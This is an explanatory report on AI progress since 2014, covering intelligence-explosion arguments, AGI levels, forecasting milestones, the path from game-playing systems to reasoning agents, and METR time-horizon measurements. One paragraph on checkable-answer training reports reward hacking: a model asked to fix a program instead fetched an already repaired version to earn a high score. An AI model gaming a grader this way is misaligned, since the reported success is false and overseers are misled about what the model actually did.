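# Has the gap between narrow AI and general, self-improving AI narrowed since 2014? The evidence and the forecasts

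## What separated narrow AI from general, self-improving AI in 2014?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field has had two goals from the start, narrow AI and general AI, as a Stanford study panel explains in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021). Narrow AI means systems that do one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, or AGI, means a system that can do most cognitive work at about human level. In 2014, every working AI system was narrow. General AI was still theoretical, and so was the possibility that a general system might take over the job of improving itself.

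Much of the excitement that year came from neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and sends on the result. Training sets these weights automatically. In supervised learning, people label a large set of examples (this photograph shows a cat, this one doesn't), the network produces an answer for each, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these shifts, the network can label photographs it wasn't trained on.

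Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards, such as points in a game, instead of labels, making it more likely to repeat the choices that led to a reward. A system that observes a situation, chooses an action and then observes the result is called an agent. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with an agreed scoring method.

A language model is a program that predicts missing words. In AI100's example, a model given the fragment "I really enjoyed reading your..." should rank "book" well above "bicycle". The original text contains the missing word, so nobody has to label the data. In 2014 language models were mostly components of speech recognisers and translation programs.

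### One machine, one job

In 2014, an image classifier labelled photographs, a speech recogniser turned sound into text, and a chess program chose moves. None could do any of the others' work, and a team that wanted a new ability generally had to collect new data and train a new system.

*Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks that Robohub republished, illustrates the state of AI at the time with two robots. Brooks thought the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, had perhaps the most volition of any robot. It came out to clean on schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture, and circled over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensors no longer picked up the rattle of dirt. But it treated a person like any other obstacle, and it had no concept of a house. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's next company, repeated tasks that people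 had taught it. It could stop when it hit someone, but it did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

Brooks reported that nobody was really trying to combine these abilities, because the technical difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. One such combination would connect a Roomba to knowledge like that of IBM's Watson, which had already beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Writing common sense down by hand hadn't worked well. By Brooks's count, Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years collecting millions of logical sentences about the everyday world, but it hadn't produced an AI system with even a simple understanding of that world.

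Others shared this view. In February 2015, Brooks, Abhinav Gupta and Andrew McAfee spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans and Robots in the Economy*. The panel said AI had advanced faster in the previous couple of years but still solved only specific tasks and lacked common sense and dexterity.

### Machines that design machines

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than this technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human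 intelligence far behind. Good thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion occurs if the loop is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. The loop could run without an explosion if each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

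Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on Good's few sentences. He argued that machines could plausibly reach human level and might then quickly go far beyond it, and that people would find it very hard to correct a superintelligent system whose goals differed from their own. Good had already raised this worry. In a passage that Bookmate reproduces, Bostrom quotes Good's remark that people would never need to invent anything else after building such a machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

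Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly warned about AI in the same year, and several people who built AI systems replied. Brooks objected to a step before Good's inference, the arrival of a machine that could start the process, and did not address the inference itself. A network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else doesn't grasp that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It has no goals, and it can't explain how it "knows" something or work out what would follow if that thing were false. Brooks did not expect faster chips to supply any of this. People had been building winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, and Brooks credited that advance to working out the mathematics of stalling, with computing power only helping. Brooks guessed that with spectacular luck the next thirty years might bring AI with the intentionality of a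 lizard, and thought a successful malevolent AI was most likely centuries off.

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) that the dystopian picture of AI wrongly equates intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals.

Etzioni's distinction holds however capable machines become, but it is only limited reassurance, because people can build a capable system and then give it goals and the means to pursue them. Brooks was predicting where the methods of 2014 would lead, and he relied heavily on the fact that there was no known route to general AI. That was good evidence about the next two or three years but much weaker evidence about the next fifteen. Neither reply addresses the conditional claim at the centre of Good's paper, which leaves open his question of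 what would happen if a machine became better than people at designing AI.

### Four distances

"Intelligence" is a poor yardstick for this dispute because the word has many meanings. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, used Marvin Minsky's label for such terms, "suitcase words", and warned that they make it treacherous to ask when machines will reach human level. The gap of 2014 has at least four parts that researchers can try to measure separately: how many kinds of tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how long it can work unaided, and how much it contributes to AI research.

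For breadth and performance the standard reference is a Google DeepMind paper. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define performance by comparison with people on a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. Above the lowest level the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English competes against people who are fluent and literate in English. These are the levels, with the paper's own examples, some of which date from well after 2014:

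| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
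| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None |

A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging, even though they wrote short essays and simple code at the higher Competent level. A model can therefore improve a great deal at what it already does well without moving up a level.

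Definitions of AGI also differ widely on this scale. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level best matches many existing definitions. They think OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, better fits Virtuoso, two levels higher.

A cautious reader might not want to rely too heavily on the breadth column, and the paper gives reasons for that caution.

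It doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, beyond a guess that the share is very high but probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objected to treating generality as either "narrow" or "general" and proposed five degrees of it, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, criticizes existing benchmarks for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

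Morris and colleagues describe how independently AI works using a ladder of autonomy. At the bottom, a person does everything. On higher rungs, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work and finally a fully autonomous agent. The ladder describes who is in charge, which is partly a choice, since people may keep a very capable system on a low rung because the task is risky or because they enjoy doing it themselves. It also doesn't measure task length, so a second measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, for a system to succeed with a stated probability such as 50%. Task length here indicates difficulty, not how long the system runs. A Roomba could run unsupervised for a good while in 2014, but it was repeating a few short behaviours.

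Morris and colleagues offer no scale for how much an AI system contributes to AI research, and they mention recursive self-improvement only among the risks that some people associate with AGI. Yet Good's argument depends on that contribution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who assume a long wait should reconsider if AI systems automate more than half of AI research. In 2014 people did that research with the help of ordinary software.

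A system can close one of these gaps completely without narrowing another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the clearest example. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it does this better than the world's top scientists. But it is as narrow as a cat classifier, and can't summarise a paper about proteins or write the code for its successor.

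### Five milestones

Forecasters repeatedly predict dates for five events, three of which come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

The least demanding is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Programmers could still be better than an AC at some parts of the job, and a company with an AC might well keep its programmers too.

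AI research requires both coding and what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both skills. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), requires a SAR to qualify as an AC as well, so by definition a SAR cannot arrive before an AC.

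Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. In a thought experiment by the AI Futures Project, a TED-AI placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. TED-AI ranks above SAR because AI research is only one of many kinds of cognitive work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a SAR as an AI that can "narrowly" take over AI research, so a SAR could in principle still be poor at law or medicine. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to build a TED-AI soon afterwards, but that is a prediction about how well the loop works and isn't part of the definition.

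The last two milestones come from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Taken literally, they are more demanding than TED-AI because they include physical work and require the machines to be cheaper. This ranking is not certain, since TED-AI has to match top experts and the survey definitions refer only to "human workers".

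HLMI and FAOL have no clear order. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, and Grace and colleagues remark that the two look like nearly the same event. Yet the researchers they surveyed put FAOL about seventy years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that respondents may have taken FAOL to require adoption, contrary to the question's wording. The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

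The initials HLMI do not have a fixed meaning either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used them for "human-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is much less demanding than one that covers every task.

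## How did systems built for one task give way to systems that do many?

The first move away from building one system per task was a learning method that suited many tasks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a DeepMind program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick actions, but no information about any particular game. A neural network took in the last four frames and estimated, for each action, the total future reward if the program took that action now. The program usually picked the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked at random so that it would also try actions it had been underrating.

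Nobody supplied the correct numbers. Training used the fact that correct estimates have to agree with each other from one moment to the next:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Where the two sides differed, the algorithm adjusted the network's weights to bring them closer. It trained on random examples from a store of past play because consecutive frames are too alike to work well as training data in sequence.

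With the same design and settings for each game, the method beat earlier programs on six of seven games and a human expert on three. DeepMind then extended it to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

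But each game had its own network. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, stress the difference between reusing a design and reusing the trained weights, and the Atari player reused only the design. Reusing the design raised performance on individual games and spared researchers from inventing a new method for each one, but it didn't make any trained system broader.

### Fewer built-in rules, still one game each

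DeepMind's next programs needed less and less human knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, though its training still exploited the symmetry of the Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which did not use this symmetry and was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

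AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. A search then explores hundreds of possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. Training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the actual results of its games, which improves the next search.

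After four hours of training on thousands of Google's specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This was a limited kind of self-improvement, because training improved AlphaZero's play without changing its learning algorithm, which people had written.

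MuZero didn't need to be given the rules either. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues had the program learn its own model of each game, which predicts the reward, the likely best move and the eventual outcome after any imagined sequence of actions. The model needs to represent only what helps with those predictions, not the whole board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

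DeepMind still trained a separate AlphaZero for each board game, and Reed and colleagues describe the same practice in later board-game work. By then people had to build almost no knowledge into these systems, but each trained player was still as narrow as the chess programs of 2014. These methods also depended on easy, unlimited practice and an unambiguous score, which few jobs offer.

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to do many tasks with the same weights. Reed and colleagues converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. The network had 1.2 billion weights and learned to predict the next word or action in sequences from 604 control tasks and several collections of text and images. It could caption a photograph, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with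 a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the control tasks it scored over 50%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a specialist system's performance.

Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating recordings of specialist reinforcement learning systems that had already mastered them. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, so a larger network might have closed some of that gap.

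Gato generally needed more training to learn something new. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that included 500 human demonstrations, it could stack a blue block on a green one 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained from scratch. Its earlier training did not help with Boxing, an Atari game it had not been trained on, and a network with random starting weights learned the game better. Gato gained a lot of breadth but lost some performance, and its tasks were still short, with a block-stacking attempt lasting twenty seconds.

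### Predicting the next token

Gato's design came from language models, which had already become broad in another way. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training a language model. The model processes a stretch of text from the web, books or other sources and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is zero when every correct token gets a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as those probabilities approach 0.

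Predicting the next token requires many skills because people used many skills to write the text. To predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", it helps to know some geography. Predicting the end of a worked sum requires arithmetic, and predicting the second half of a bilingual page requires translation. The network uses the same weights for all these predictions, so anything it learns about grammar or logic from one passage can lower its loss on others. But a skill that rarely affects the next token has little effect on the average loss, and a small network may never learn it.

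GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, showed how much breadth this could produce. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without adjusting its weights for the individual tasks. They described each task in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and usually added some solved examples. GPT-3 continued the text, and the most likely continuation was often a correct answer.

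In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words with a random symbol or space between letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". It got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred examples. The task is so artificial that it probably didn't appear in the training text. Brown and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt, although they left open how often such learning is only recognizing a pattern from training.

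"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, checked whether the model had memorised arithmetic. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data in the forms searched for, yet GPT-3 solved 80% of such problems when given examples. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and on many benchmarks it still scored below models trained specifically for them.

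With GPT-3, people could set up a new language task by writing a paragraph of instructions instead of collecting a new dataset and training the model further. This was the largest single gain in breadth in this history, though the model's performance varied from task to task. On its own, GPT-3 only produced text and could not check a result or carry out a long piece of work.

### What ten times more compute buys

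OpenAI had reason to expect a much larger model to perform better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, data and training compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss.

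Their advice to put most of a larger compute budget into larger models held up less well. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

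Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in one of the three methods behind that result, where a fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula supports the equal-growth rule:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data.

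Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.97. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many of each. The predicted loss then falls to 1.92, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.6%.

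The gain from a tenfold increase in scale seems small, but smaller models already predict the easy tokens well, so the gain comes disproportionately from tokens that depend on something harder, like the result of a calculation. In Brown and colleagues' tests, a model with 13 billion weights solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full GPT-3, with about thirteen times as many weights, got nearly all of them right.

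The formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that total loss can fall smoothly while some individual tasks improve, some level off and some get worse. Researchers have also mostly obtained the formula's exponents by fitting curves to experiments, with little theory to explain them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer the first theory that predicts one of these exponents for real text when data is the bottleneck. They use only two properties of the language: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra stretch of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely matched the results of small models they trained on two datasets. The theory helps explain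 the smooth fall in loss, but it doesn't predict when a model will be able to do a particular job.

### From continuing text to solving problems

A pretrained model continues documents, so it may follow a question with a list of similar questions, as some web pages do, instead of answering it. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. Developers commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward.

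OpenAI's ChatGPT brought this kind of model to a large audience at the end of 2022. Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining and adds comparatively little knowledge. Its main effect was to let people use the model's existing range of abilities by asking in ordinary language, without designing a prompt full of examples. Users also rated the tuned models' answers more highly. But people can prefer a wrong answer if it is well written, and their judgements are least reliable on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

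A computer can judge the results of some tasks. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who work on this kind of training and describe how it works. Each task has a prompt and a grader, such as a set of tests that a corrected program must pass. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful approaches more likely. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing because no approach did better than another. Developers therefore want tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, perhaps once in 64 or 128 attempts.

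The grader scores the outcome, so the model can use any method that reaches it. Models trained this way write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, trying different approaches and checking their work. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the extra tokens give it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. AlphaZero had also played better with more time per move, but its designers had programmed the search. A reasoning model searches in words, so the same process can be applied to a proof, a bug or a travel plan.

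This brought back the method used for the game-playing systems, but started from a broad pretrained model instead of random weights. Performance rose most on tasks with checkable answers, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry. Longer chains of reasoning also let models work through problems with more steps. Because AI research is largely writing and running code, training on code, unlike training on Go, directly affected how much AI could contribute to that research.

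Simple tests can be unreliable. Barber and Denain's interviewees were most worried about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. In one example, a model that was supposed to repair a program instead looked up a later version that somebody had already repaired. Much valuable work also has no simple test. For example, a program may pass every check and still be badly designed.

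### Tools, and the software around the model

A model that only writes text can't edit a file or look something up, however well it reasons. The software that lets it do these things is called a harness, or scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness.

Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The harness puts the request into the prompt, along with a description of the available tools. The model writes a command to search the files, the harness runs it, and the output goes back into the prompt. The model then writes a command to change a line of code, and the harness runs the tests and returns any error messages. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. The harness may also store notes or shorten a long record, because the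 model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

The loop of acting and checking the result did the most to extend how long a system could work unaided. A model that receives an error message can recover from a mistake that would have ruined a single long answer. Tools also widened the range of tasks, since a model could now work with anything that had a programming interface or a screen. They did not change the model's weights, so an agent that struggles through a task today starts tomorrow with the same model, plus any notes saved by the software that runs it.

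How much of an agent's success belongs to the harness is harder to say, because studies disagree:

| Source | Comparison | Difference between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on a benchmark of software repairs | Up to 11% and up to 15% |
| Vats and Golev | Two models, three harnesses, 50 command-line tasks | 0 to 8 percentage points |
| Donahue | 64 same-model pairs across nine benchmarks | Median of 16 points, maximum of 48 |

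Epoch AI concluded that the choice of scaffold, or harness, affected overall performance in that kind of test more than any other single factor. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found a smaller effect on success, but up to a fortyfold difference in the tokens used per solved task. Its comparison is clean because the harnesses ran on the same tasks, but its sample of two models and fifty tasks is small. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) is much broader in scope and finds the largest gaps. These results suggest that replacing a poor harness with a good one helps a great deal, but that choosing among competent harnesses matters much less.

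### How general is a 2026 system?

The separate systems of 2014 have merged in the sense that the same general model in a frontier system of 2026 can write code and fill in spreadsheets. Developers can change the tools and instructions without training a new network. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the reuse of one core across tools and departments as a main economic attraction of generalist agents.

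The training behind that model is much less uniform. Barber and Denain describe an industry that builds environments where models practice particular kinds of work. These include imitation websites, copies of office software, and a simulated financial terminal with questions about company growth rates. A single task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to create, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. That would still be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Labs keep most of the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's ability comes from this practice.

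Specialist systems still help to train general ones. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an attempt to train one agent to operate several computer programs. Training it directly on all of them at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained a single model on the specialists' successful attempts, followed by further training on the whole set of programs, and this generalist outperformed the specialists combined. Gato had also learned from specialists, but it usually performed worse than they did.

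Much task-specific work has moved from separate systems into the training of one system. How far this counts as general AI depends on how much each new skill helps with others. There is some evidence that skills transfer. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph had been taken by zooming in and reasoning about the details, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do that. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed that practice in mathematics carries over to other abilities less well. If transfer is strong, developers can cover most cognitive work with a manageable collection of training environments. Otherwise, they will have to keep building new ones for each occupation, and the model will be broad mainly because they have trained it on so many things.

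## How much have capabilities risen, and how is the rise measured?

No single benchmark can compare the models of 2019 with those of 2026. Every 2019 model scores near zero on a test hard enough to separate two recent models, and most of the recent models get nearly full marks on a test that a 2019 model could partly pass. Researchers have found two main solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index.

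### Task length as a measure of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. Software can score every task automatically.

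Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, were then timed doing most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

Each AI model attempted the same tasks about eight times, in a harness that let it use tools. A run counted as a success if it reached a target based on human performance. Success became less likely as tasks got longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline for each model. Their formula is equivalent to this one:

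p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when p is plotted against the logarithm of task length. On that scale, one hour and two hours are as far apart as ten hours and twenty.

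METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes (70 minutes). Both horizons come from one curve. For p to be 0.8, (t / h)^β has to be 1/4, so with t = 70 and h = 719, β is about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

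The curve is shallow, so a user who wants high reliability is limited to much shorter tasks. Taken literally, it reaches 99% only for tasks of about 20 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is ten times shorter, which suggests that the length of task a model can sometimes finish has grown faster than the length it can finish dependably.

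The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long AI agents spend on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

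The people METR timed were also new to the projects they worked on, while most professionals know their own work well. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using a small set of fixes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour task would take somebody familiar with the project between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

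### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Part of the gain came from better recovery from mistakes. In 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. This happened in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, although o1 more often gave up too early.

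The paper also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later measurements support this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The original tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so the new tasks shortened both estimates by about a fifth. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

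Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in the last row below. The other rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
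| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The time horizon's growth over a year depends heavily on its doubling time. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times in a year and grows by a factor of about 3.3. With a doubling time of 105 days, which lies between METR's two recent estimates, it doubles about 3.5 times and grows by a factor of about 11. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 39 hours at the slower rate, or about one working week, and about 134 hours at the faster rate, or more than three working weeks.

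The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, attributes the current pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

The same proportional increase in human time may not make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

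Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so it probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. It can't explain the later growth, all of which took place above the stretch. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew sixfold in about ten months, doubling about every four months.

The human times are another source of error, because METR's method treats each one as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much more sensitive to error. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28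 to 47%. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

The growth rate is more reliable than any individual horizon estimate, because an error that makes every estimate twice as long as it should be does not change how often horizons double.

### Running out of long tasks

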